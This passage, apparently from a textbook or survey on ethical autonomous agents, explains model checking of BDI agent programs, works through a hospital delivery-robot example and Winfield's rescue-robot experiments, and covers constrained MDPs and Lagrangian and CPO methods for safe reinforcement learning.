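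The researchers tried two reasoners. The utilitarian one adds up the values of an action's consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. The Kantian one forbids any action that uses a person as a means unless that person also benefits from one of the action's goals. If the children are noisy while a parent wants to wrap presents, both agents turn on the console, because the children benefit from the wrapping. If the parent wants to watch television, only the utilitarian agent turns it on. The Kantian reasoner can't choose among the actions it permits, and on an ordinary evening it permits evacuating the house as well as switching on the lights. JUNO therefore passes the permitted actions to the utilitarian reasoner.

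For the proof, the researchers treated the truth of each context's condition as incoming information and had AJPF explore every possible sequence of changes. The property was

□ (B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

where D means that the agent has attempted an action. A single bad state can't violate this property, because the agent might still evacuate later. A violation is an endless run in which the agent believes that there is a fire and never attempts to evacuate from then on. The number of states is finite, so an endless run has to go round a loop somewhere, and AJPF looks for a loop that contains no evacuation. It found none with either reasoner.

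The proof establishes that the agent will attempt to evacuate, but not that anyone gets out. The property holds even if the door is jammed. It also sets no deadline, because ◇ allows any finite delay, so an agent that dealt with the noisy children first would still satisfy it as long as it eventually responded to the fire.

In Dennis and Fisher's terms, ETHAN's four properties test whether an agent applies its ethical policy correctly, and JUNO's property tests whether the agent does the right thing in one situation. The second kind of test is especially useful when people can edit the values. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues imagine a user who changes their mind about screen time. A new check would show whether the edit had broken the fire rule and, if so, would give a counterexample showing the combination of contexts in which the rule fails. The proof covers only contexts that someone has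 written down.

### State explosion

Every extra yes-or-no belief can double the number of states, and every extra agent multiplies the total by its own number of states. Engineers call this state explosion. The ETHAN scenario has 54 states, and the JUNO paper reports neither a state count nor a running time, so the ethical examples give little indication of how severe the problem gets.

AJPF is slow even for a model checker, because it has to execute a Java interpreter to compute each next state. Dennis and colleagues reduced the work by treating stretches of the interpreter's code as single steps and by checking properties only once per reasoning cycle, but they still describe the tool as not fast.

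Dennis, Fisher and Webster later timed AJPF in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* on an agent that leads four satellites into formation while messages from them arrive in any order. AJPF took 11 minutes to check the simplest property, that the leader never believes something bad has happened, and 22 minutes to check the fifth, which was longer. It crashed on the sixth while building the automaton.

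They then used AJPF only to build the graph of states and exported the graph to SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. SPIN checked all six properties, taking between 4 and 24 seconds for each. This hardly speeds up checking a single property, because building the graph takes nearly all the time. But an engineer with several properties to check can build the graph once and reuse it. Going by the published timings, a graph that covers all six takes 22 minutes to build and just over a minute to check, whereas AJPF alone takes 80 minutes for the five it can check. However, a certifier has to approve two tools instead of one.

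Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, give the clearest picture of growth. Their three warehouse robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station, and they compete for space on the way. The properties concern safe battery levels and safe locations. The researchers' tool uses the agent language's own interpreter to work out the next states, then passes the graph to an established model checker such as NuSMV. These are three of their ten cases:

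| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the graph | Time to check it with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, the same for all robots | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Two, from different stations | 22,572 | 1.8 hours | 4 minutes |
| Three, from a mix of stations | 45,743 | 7 hours | 24 minutes |

From the smallest case to the largest, the number of states grows about 25-fold and the building time about 277-fold. The number of states depends on the kind of work as well as the amount. When each robot makes three deliveries from a single station, the graph has 22,652 states, about half as many as with the mix.

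Seven hours may be acceptable, because the checking happens before the robot starts work and, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, doesn't slow the agent down in operation. It is more of a nuisance during development, when every change to the program requires rebuilding the graph.

Engineers can get an answer sooner in a few ways. Yang and Holvoet check each robot alone, then check all the robots together for every combination of one delivery per robot. Three robots and two possible deliveries give eight combinations, and the two they timed took about one and a half and three and a half minutes to build. Any error this finds is real, but finding none is not a proof, because an error might appear only after a longer sequence of deliveries. Dennis and colleagues prefer to check each agent separately against every combination of inputs and then combine the results by logical deduction. This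 gives a proof, but somebody has to carry out the deduction.

Another option is to check individual runs instead of all possible runs. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) presents a tool that tests each step in a finite sequence of states and actions against a set of rules, such as "this condition inhibits that action". The check always terminates. The hospital could run a similar tool on the logs of 10,000 trips. If it found no violations, that would show that the robot had obeyed its rules on those trips, but not that it would obey them on the next one.

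### The delivery robot

The hospital robot's program is small enough to check by hand. The strict requirement is that the robot never enters the ward while it believes the corridor is open, and a second formula requires it to check the corridor first. The original two-plan program fails the second formula, with a one-step counterexample in which the robot drives into the ward without checking the corridor.

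A third plan repairs this:

```
new goal: deliver  :  does not believe corridor_checked      <-  look at corridor
new goal: deliver  :  believes corridor_checked,
                      believes corridor_open                 <-  take corridor
new goal: deliver  :  believes corridor_checked,
                      does not believe corridor_open         <-  enter ward
```

Suppose that the robot keeps to its route once it has set off, and that new reports about the corridor can arrive at any time after it has looked. Before it delivers, it can be in six states:

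| State | Latest action | Believes the corridor is open | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 1 |
| 1 | Looked at corridor | No, still waiting for a report | 1, 2 or 4 |
| 2 | Took corridor | Yes | 2, 3 or delivered |
| 3 | Took corridor | No | 2, 3 or delivered |
| 4 | Entered ward | No | 4, 5 or delivered |
| 5 | Entered ward | Yes | 4, 5 or delivered |

The second formula now holds, because the robot has checked the corridor in both of the states where it has entered the ward. The first formula causes trouble. The obvious way to write it for AJPF is

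□ (B corridor_open → ¬ A enter_ward)

and the checker returns the run 0, 1, 4, 5 as a counterexample. In that run, the robot entered the ward while the corridor was closed, and then a report came in that the corridor had reopened. It did nothing wrong. The formula fails because A enter_ward stays true for as long as entering the ward is the robot's latest action, so it really means "has entered". The engineer chose the word "enter" to avoid exactly this problem, and the operator brings it back.

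AJPF has no operator for "at the next step", partly because it isn't always clear what counts as one step of a BDI program. But it does have "until", written U, and that is enough for a single delivery:

¬ (¬ A enter_ward U (A enter_ward ∧ B corridor_open))

This rules out any run in which the robot believes that the corridor is open when it first enters the ward. The robot can enter the ward only by moving from state 1 to state 4, where it does not hold that belief, so the formula is true in every run. If the programmer left "does not believe corridor_open" out of the ward plan, the robot could go straight from state 1 to state 5, and the checker would return that run as a counterexample.

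The robot also has to make progress, but the requirement that it eventually believes it has delivered the medicine is false in this model. The robot can wait in state 1 forever for a report that never comes, or switch between states 2 and 3 without ever arriving. To rule out these runs, the engineer has to assume that reports arrive and that trips end. Both assumptions are about the sensors, the motors and the building, so searching the robot's program cannot confirm them.

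## From the agent's choices to what happens in the world

A model checker can prove that the delivery robot never sets off across the ward while it believes the corridor is open. A patient may still get hurt if the sensor reports that an open corridor is closed, the robot drifts off its route, or someone is sitting on the corridor floor. In each case, the robot chose the best plan given its beliefs, and the proof about its choices still holds.

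In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues treat this gap as unavoidable because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. They add that people judge each other in a similar way, and consider a person to have behaved safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. An engineer should therefore prove that the agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous option. If it does harm anyway, its beliefs were wrong, and Fisher and colleagues call it "innocent".

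In logical terms, the engineer moves from facts to beliefs:

| About the world | About the agent |
|---|---|
| □ ¬bad: nothing bad ever happens | □ B ¬bad: the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening |
| ◇ good: something good eventually happens | ◇ B good: the agent eventually believes that it has happened |

Dennis and colleagues set out this translation in their paper on practical verification, where they paraphrase the top right formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That condition is weaker than the formula, because a robot with no bump sensor would meet it on every trip, including those where it hit patients.

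### Deriving a claim about the world

To get from the agent's beliefs to facts about the world, the engineer first model-checks the agent in an unrestricted environment, which may send it any combination of inputs at any time. The engineer then writes separate statements about the sensors, the motors and the surroundings, and combines them with the checked property to deduce a claim about the whole system. The engineer has to repeat the model checking if the agent's program changes, but only the deduction if someone learns more about the environment.

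Dennis and colleagues work through a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for an earthquake survivor. AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, established that if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. The researchers then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes that it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
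- The robot believes that it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the person. By the checked property, it will eventually believe that it is in the person's square. By the second assumption, it really is there, and by the third, so is the person. By the first assumption, the robot then believes that it sees the person, which contradicts what we supposed. So the robot must find the person. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the deduction.

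Without the third assumption, the argument fails, because the survivor could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions stated explicitly, because in one large model of the robot and its surroundings they can be hidden in the code, where the people relying on the result may never see them.

Weaker assumptions can still support a useful result. Fisher and colleagues describe a satellite that has to stay on a set path. If its manoeuvres work as intended, the satellite eventually believes that it is on the path and continues to believe it. If its thrusters can fail beyond repair, the engineer can still prove that the satellite eventually either reaches this lasting belief or reports the problem to ground control.

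The hospital might want to claim that the robot bumps nobody on a trip if the corridor is open when it chooses its route. The checked property gives one step of the argument: a robot that believes the corridor is open does not enter the ward. The hospital has to assume the rest:

- If the corridor is open, the robot believes so by the time it chooses.
- A robot that takes the corridor stays in it until it delivers.
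- Nobody gets bumped in the corridor.

The first of these assumptions is less secure than it looks, because the ward plan applies whenever the robot does not believe that the corridor is open, including before any report has arrived. A late report therefore does as much harm as a wrong one. The programmer could fix this by making the ward plan wait for a report that the corridor is closed, but wrong reports would still be a problem. If the corridor is always open and 5% of the reports wrongly list it as closed, the robot causes 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 bumps per trip. That is about 10 patients bumped in 10,000 trips, even though the proof about the robot's choices holds on every trip.

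### A robot that simulates its options

Researchers have measured a gap of this kind with the small wheeled rescue robot that Dennis and Slavkovik describe. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, calls the component that simulates the robot's actions a consequence engine. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks an action that is least unsafe for the human, even if that means a collision.

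In the experiments, other robots played the humans. They headed for a virtual hole they could not detect but swerved to avoid obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way. With one such "human", it succeeded every time. With two, it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Videos of the failures showed the robot starting towards one human, detecting the other and changing course, which left it too little time to reach either.

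In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. The original robot had added up weighted scores for progress, danger and distance. The new engine filters the available actions in stages, one for each type of actor, in order of priority. Each predicted outcome has a severity. Write s(a, h) for the total severity for actors of type h if the robot takes action a. From a set of actions A, the filter for h keeps

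{ a in A : s(a, h) ≤ s(a′, h) for every a′ in A }.

The humans' filter runs first, and the robot's filter then runs on the remaining actions. If several actions pass both, a separate function picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

The original work suggested severities of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Here is how the filter would treat three possible actions:

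| Action | Severity for the human | Severity for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the goal while the human falls in | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Block the human's path, then topple into the hole | 4 | 14 |

The first filter removes the drive to the goal, and the second removes the option in which the robot falls in. Harm to the robot can never outweigh harm to a human. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield regard this as a limitation, because it might be acceptable for a robot to come too close to someone if that saved it from destruction.

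The engine adds up the severities of harms to humans. With these numbers, three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to spare three others a collision. ETHAN's ranking of concerns rules this out.

### The property that failed

For the first check, the researchers put the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the central square. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

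AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target, but not that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes they do. In one state where this happens, the second human is about to step into the hole, which lies directly between that human and the robot, so the robot can't reach the human in a single straight move without falling in first.

The researchers therefore proved a narrower property. They made the simulation tell the robot when a human was in danger and when it had a safe path to that human. These extra facts did not affect its behaviour. For the first human, h1, the property was

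□ ((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □ ¬ B fallen(h1)).

The researchers proved that if the robot ever believes that h1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to h1, it never afterwards believes that h1 has fallen in. (The printed formula closes its first bracket too early, so read literally it would be true of any run in which the danger stops even for a moment, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) They proved the same for the second human.

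It is surprising that both properties hold, because the robot should have to abandon one of the humans if both move towards the hole at once. Whenever both did, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no safe path and the property required nothing of it. This was an accident of the set-up. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the nearest point to its goal that it could safely reach. If it had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result could have been different.

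The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. The first human never falls in, and the second falls in with probability 0.71875. The physical runs came out very differently:

| Outcome | Grid model | Physical robots, 33 runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human stays out of the hole | 100% | 58% |
| Both stay out | 28% | 9% |
| Both fall in | 0% | 42% |

The grid made the robot's job easier because it could reach any square in one step. Dithering therefore did no harm, and the failure that Winfield saw on video could not occur in the model. The simulated humans also moved at random, while the physical ones headed steadily for the hole. The simulated and physical robots ran different programs, since the researchers had rewritten the engine for the checker.

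### Every choice correct, and a human in the hole

The researchers also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let the environment attach any combination of four outcomes to each one: the human falls in, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored them all.

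The engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that every alternative would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. The engine therefore applies its priorities correctly to any predictions of this form. The search did not cover the choice between three collisions and one fall, because the environment assigned each outcome to an action at most once.

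This guarantee and the 0.71875 apply to the same engine, and they don't conflict. When the hole separates the robot from the second human, the engine predicts that the human will fall in whichever move the robot makes, so any choice satisfies the first property. The proof ensures that the engine picks the best available option, but the chance of a rescue depends on which options are still open by then.

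The robot had closed off the good options itself. At the start, neither human was next to the hole, so the engine predicted no falls and rated all collision-free moves as ethically equal. It then chose by distance to the goal, which sent the robot to the far corner, on the wrong side of the hole. The engine simulates only a single action, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that it cannot recognise when an action leads to a state where all the remaining options are unethical.

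The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the door at the far end of the corridor is locked on 10% of trips and the robot can't turn round. When the door is locked, the robot has to leave through a crowded waiting room, where it bumps someone 30% of the time. An engine that looks one move ahead picks the corridor, because entering it harms nobody. But over the whole trip, the corridor causes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 bumps on average, against 0.02 for the ward. Checking every possible input would not reveal the problem, because each choice is correct by the engine's one-move standard.

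### A later version on walking robots

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a successor built for NAO robots, which are small humanoids. An ethical layer sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the robot. For each task, a simulator predicts how close the robot and the human will come to danger. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A BDI program then picks a task, and a recorder logs the reasons for the choice.

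The researchers used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test case, without endorsing them. The program compares tasks first by how far they keep the human from danger, then by how well they carry out a human's order, and finally by how far they keep the robot from danger. Two tasks that both keep the human beyond a set distance from danger count as equal in the first comparison.

In the trials, a second NAO played the human and walked towards a dangerous object. The ethical robot intercepted this stand-in, even when it had an order to carry out. Its timing predictions were off, and in some trials it approached from the side, but it replanned about once a second and still succeeded. The researchers had programmed the stand-in to walk at half the robot's speed and to stop within half a metre of it. The simulator also modelled humans as stopping this way, so the trials could not test whether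 a real person would stop.

For the proof, AJPF checked a Java translation of the decision program. It treated the results of the comparisons between tasks as inputs that could take any value, and tested one property for each law:

- If the robot adopts a task, no alternative is better for the human's safety by the program's own comparison.
- If the task carries out the human's order less well than an alternative, that alternative puts the human in more danger.
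- If the task puts the robot in more danger than an alternative, that alternative is worse for the order or for the human.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each check took less than a minute, but with three tasks the researchers gave up after a week.

The unrestricted environment also produced a false alarm. Bremner and colleagues wanted to prove that the robot always ends up choosing some task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the environment reported that task 1 beat task 2, task 2 beat task 3 and task 3 beat task 1. No task was then the best, so the program chose none. Real distances can't produce such a cycle, so the researchers added the assumption that comparisons are consistent and supported it with an informal proof from basic facts about objects in space. The three-task model then had 1.7 million states. All the properties held, and the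 checks for the three laws each took between 64 and 77 hours.

The researchers considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the program chose among five (two original destinations and three interception points). The result probably carries over because the comparisons are consistent, though the search did not cover five tasks. The proof also assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct. The new layer looks further ahead than the old engine because each task is a whole walk rather than a single move, but it doesn't account for what the robot will be able to do afterward.

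### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer would have objected to all of this on more basic grounds. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs running on a machine. A running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing partly against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that deductive reasoning can in principle establish, from a program's text, all the consequences of executing it.

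Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denying that their field promised absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that a proof can be conclusive about abstract objects, or can apply to a physical system given certain assumptions, but can't do both. He thought verification could be useful, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

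Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepts the distinction but rejects the pessimism. A theorem about a mathematical model holds for the physical thing only as far as the model fits it, and usually nobody can prove the fit. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and people can still have good evidence that a model fits, either because they built the thing and understand it or because the model has predicted its behaviour well. He thinks models of computers are better supported than most, because engineers know how computers work.

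More recent practice supports this reply. Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that someone has to address every simplifying assumption, though not necessarily with a proof. His example is seL4, a verified kernel, which is the core program of an operating system. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users intended. Researchers who tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, found bugs in its unverified parts.

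Barwise's reply is strongest for the processor, which engineers designed to match a specification, and weaker for the people around a robot, because nobody designed them to match the model. In Winfield's experiments, even the "humans" were machines that the researchers had programmed, and the grid still left out the most common way that both were lost. Fetzer's warning therefore matters more for ethical robots than for the software he was writing about.

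The hospital can at least test its assumptions one at a time. It can compare the robot's beliefs about the corridor with a log from the corridor door, and count bumps in the corridor. A mismatch would show which step of the argument has failed. Trips when the corridor really is closed need separate evidence, because the strict requirement then allows the robot to use the ward, where each crossing still carries a 2% chance of bumping a patient.

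## Computing or training a decision policy under an ethical limit

The looser requirement, at most 0.01 bumps per trip on average, calls for different methods. An engineer who trusts the robot's MDP can calculate the fastest decision policy that stays within the limit. An engineer who doesn't know the probabilities has to train the robot instead, and keeping a robot within a limit is much harder while it is still learning.

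### Counting visits

The calculation describes a decision policy by x(s, a), the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s during one trip. Researchers who study constrained MDPs call this quantity an occupancy measure, and *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) defines it this way. If the robot enters the ward on 30% of its trips, x(start, take the ward) is 0.3.

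With these numbers, the average reward and the average cost are both simple sums:

J_r = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)  and  J_c = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a),

where r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the expected reward and cost of taking a in s. The numbers have to fit together, though, because the robot must leave each state as often as it arrives there. Write b(s′) for the probability that a trip starts in s′. With T for the transition probabilities, as before, the flow constraint is

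Σₐ x(s′, a) = b(s′) + Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a)  for every state s′,

and no x may be negative. Any numbers that satisfy these constraints belong to some decision policy. To recover it, divide x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking a in s.

The engineer maximizes J_r subject to the flow constraints and J_c ≤ d. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

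The delivery robot needs four numbers: how often it takes the corridor, how often it takes the ward, how often it then drives through an occupied ward, and how often it then drives through an empty one.

```
minimise     7 corridor + 4 occupied + 4 empty
subject to   corridor + ward = 1
             occupied = 0.2 ward
             empty    = 0.8 ward
             0.1 occupied ≤ 0.01
             no number below 0
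```

The first three constraints are the flow constraints, and the fourth is the ethical limit, which allows at most 0.1 drives through an occupied ward per trip. The robot can therefore enter the ward on at most half of its trips. The average trip takes 7 − 3 × ward minutes, where ward is the fraction of trips through the ward, so the fastest allowed policy enters on exactly half and averages 5.5 minutes. The rule-based robot takes 7 minutes whenever it believes that the corridor is open. Over 10,000 trips, the constrained policy saves 250 hours compared with the 7-minute route and bumps about 100 patients.

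### A coin toss before each trip

A robot with this decision policy tosses a coin at the start of every trip. The only two decision policies without a coin are always taking the ward, which breaks the limit, and always taking the corridor, which is 1.5 minutes slower.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every decision policy that is best without the limit would break it, then the best policy within the limit uses the whole allowance. If a policy left some allowance unused, mixing in a little of a policy that is best without the limit would raise the reward and still respect the limit, so it could not be the best. To be the best, a policy without randomness would have to hit the limit exactly, which is rarely possible in a finite model.

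However, the robot needs to randomise in at most one state, no matter how large the model is. A solvable linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the constraints that keep variables from going negative. This program has one flow constraint per state plus the ethical limit, and every state the robot visits needs at least one nonzero variable. At most one state can therefore have a second nonzero variable, which it would need for a random choice between actions.

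Some people will object to a decision policy that makes even one random choice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) warns that randomised decisions are hard to explain and to answer for. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random decision policies from its planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision. But banning randomness makes the calculation much harder. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding the best decision policy without randomness is NP-hard even with a single limit, so no known efficient method works for every large problem.

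The hospital may do better to base the robot's route on how urgent each delivery is. Suppose half of the deliveries are urgent, and a minute saved on an urgent delivery counts double. Once the state records urgency, the linear program's solution sends every urgent delivery through the ward and every other delivery by the corridor. The average is still 0.01 bumps per trip, and the robot no longer tosses a coin. A coin toss in the solution can therefore be a sign that the model leaves out something that should determine the route. If only 40% of deliveries were urgent, though, the robot would still have to toss a coin for the rest, because the urgent deliveries would not use up the whole allowance.

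### The price of a bump

For a limit d between 0 and 0.02, the best average trip takes 7 − 150d minutes, so each bump the hospital allows saves 150 minutes of robot time. A penalty of 150 minutes per bump is also the point at which the robot with a rewritten reward switched between the ward and the corridor.

To see why the two numbers agree, write w for the share of trips through the ward and λ for a penalty in minutes per bump. Add the penalty to the travel time, but charge it only for bumps above the limit:

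L(w, λ) = 7 − 3w + λ(0.02w − 0.01) = 7 − 0.01λ + (0.02λ − 3)w.

The function L is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The factor in front of w changes sign at λ = 150, so the robot switches there from always taking the ward (w = 1) to never taking it (w = 0). At exactly 150, the factor is zero and L is 5.5 for every w. The mix is then one of the best choices, but so is always taking the ward, which breaks the limit, so even the correct penalty doesn't ensure that the robot mixes.

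*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the general reason a fixed penalty can fail to replace a limit. The penalty turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the limit, no fixed penalty can make the best policy under the limit the only optimal one.

If the hospital thought a bump was as bad as a fixed number of lost minutes, it would want the route through the ward used always or never, and a limit of 0.01 would make no sense. The limit makes sense if the hospital has some other reason to cap the total, such as the number of injuries it is willing to take responsibility for.

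### Two kinds of promise in one program

The planner that Svegliato and colleagues built works with occupancy measures, so it can hold a "never" and an "on average" side by side. In these terms, the forbidden-state test becomes

T(s, a, f) x(s, a) = 0  for every s and a,

and the tolerance on neglected duties becomes a cap on a weighted sum of the x(s, a), like J_c ≤ d. Both constraints are linear, and Svegliato and colleagues suggest combining ethical tests by requiring the agent to pass all of them.

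Suppose the hospital robot could also take a 3-minute short cut through the operating area, which the hospital wants it never to enter. The engineer makes the operating area a forbidden state, and the robot still uses the ward on half of its trips and the corridor on the other half. Suppose the engineer instead counted each visit as 0.02 toward the tolerance, the same as an average ward crossing. The robot would then cut through the operating area on half of its trips and never use the ward, because the short cut saves more time for the same share of the tolerance.

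Svegliato and colleagues tested the two constraints separately in driving simulations. When they forbade both hazardous and inconsiderate driving, the car drove at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and slowly in heavy traffic on every road. Under the other constraint, with the largest tolerance, it did the same on every road except the first, where it drove at normal speed in heavy traffic and sometimes above the speed limit in light traffic.

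Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 also cut the loss in task performance, from 16–24% across the three journeys to 7–19%. The forbidden states cannot be adjusted in this way. But on the route that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the pedestrians on the first road bore all the additional risk. A limit on the total cannot prevent this, so an engineer who objects would need a separate limit for each road.

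### Learning the price by breaking the limit

The linear program needs a number for every pair of state and action, and it needs the transition probabilities. A robot that steers by camera has far too many states for this, and a new robot has no reliable probabilities. In such cases, engineers use reinforcement learning, and the most common way to respect a limit is to adjust the penalty during training. After each round of trips, the learner applies the update

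λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty goes up after a round over the limit and down after a round under it. Because the method alternates between improving the decision policy (the primal variable) and adjusting the multiplier (the dual variable), researchers call it primal-dual or Lagrangian training.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a penalty of zero and changes it by 20 minutes after each round. For simplicity, assume that it measures its bump rate exactly and always finds the best route for the current penalty.

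| Round | Penalty per bump | Route | Bumps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 rising to 140 minutes | Ward | 0.02 |
| 9 | 160 minutes | Corridor | 0 |
| 10 | 140 minutes | Ward | 0.02 |
| 11 | 160 minutes | Corridor | 0 |

With 1,000 trips per round, the robot bumps about 160 patients in the first eight rounds, when the limit allows 80. After that, it switches route every round. The later rounds average 0.01 bumps per trip, but within each round the robot takes the same route on every trip, and the finished robot will do the same. If training stops after round 10, the hospital gets a robot that always goes through the ward.

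*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates essentially the same problem, with one state, two actions and a limit that requires an even mix of the two. When the multiplier changed slowly and the decision policy quickly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. When the speeds were reversed, the policy settled on the even mix, but it took a long time and wobbled on the way. According to the post, nearly all published methods of this kind use a slow multiplier.

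Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a theorem supports that arrangement. But the theorem concerns the multiplier, so the delivery robot's penalty could settle at 150 minutes while its route kept switching.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the switching instead of suppressing it. The multiplier becomes part of the agent's state and keeps changing after training. A delivery robot built this way would carry its penalty over from trip to trip, taking the ward when the penalty was low and the corridor when it was high, and so stay near the limit on average. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, look for methods whose decision policies converge during training, so that an engineer can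 use the last one.

Neural networks change gradually, which softens the switching but adds a delay. *SGPC* (2026) describes a cycle near the limit in which the multiplier falls once the learner is safe, the reward dominates again, and the learner drifts back over the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to the update rule. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising while the learner is over the limit and takes just as long to come down.

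*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* adds two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing. Zhang and colleagues find this version very sensitive to its settings. They add a running estimate of other disturbances to the cost, and report up to 74% fewer violations on standard benchmarks. Their method also replaces the limit d with a target that starts at the learner's current cost and tightens towards d. This makes training smoother but allows violations early on by design, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a ward with patients.

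For a fixed decision policy, the best multiplier is zero until the average cost exceeds the limit and then jumps to its maximum, even if the learner knows the cost exactly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this jump with a smooth response. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to supply a multiplier for each state, and reports fewer violations during training than methods with a single multiplier. A limit that applies in every state is much stricter than one on the whole trip. A robot that has just found the ward occupied faces 0.1 expected bumps, ten times the hospital's limit, so under a limit in every state it could not use the ward at all.

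### Limiting the damage of each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method designed to keep every decision policy within the limit during training, not only the final one. CPO collects runs with the current decision policy and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of nearby ones. It then picks the decision policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose average distance from the current one is at most δ. The estimates come from states that the current decision policy visited, so they are accurate only for a new one that behaves much like it.

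Achiam and colleagues proved that the new decision policy satisfies

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later costs, and ε measures how much a single step under the new decision policy can change the expected cost in the worst state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.01 would allow the total cost to exceed the limit by 14.

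The working algorithm doesn't fully provide even this guarantee. Achiam and colleagues had a version of the update that would always satisfy the limit, but its steps were too small to be useful. In the version they ran, CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations estimated from a sample of runs, then shrinks the step until the estimates satisfy the limit. If an update overshoots so far that no nearby decision policy is acceptable, CPO makes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. To leave a margin, they also added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

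Sampling error is a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose the delivery robot always goes through the ward, which causes 0.02 bumps per trip, and estimates its bump rate from 100 trips. With a probability of about 40%, it will record at most one bump, and a learner that correctly checks this estimate against the limit of 0.01 will accept the decision policy even though its true bump rate is twice the limit.

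In simulated tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while primal-dual training often overshot or undershot the limit and usually settled within it only at the end. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties when training a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot ignored the zone, and with a penalty of 5, it did not learn to earn any reward.

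Newer methods still use CPO's main idea. After a violation, *CSPO* (2026) calculates the smallest update that would bring the learner back to the limit, then aims for only part of that correction because noisy estimates could make the full correction too aggressive.

### How often trained agents stay within the limit

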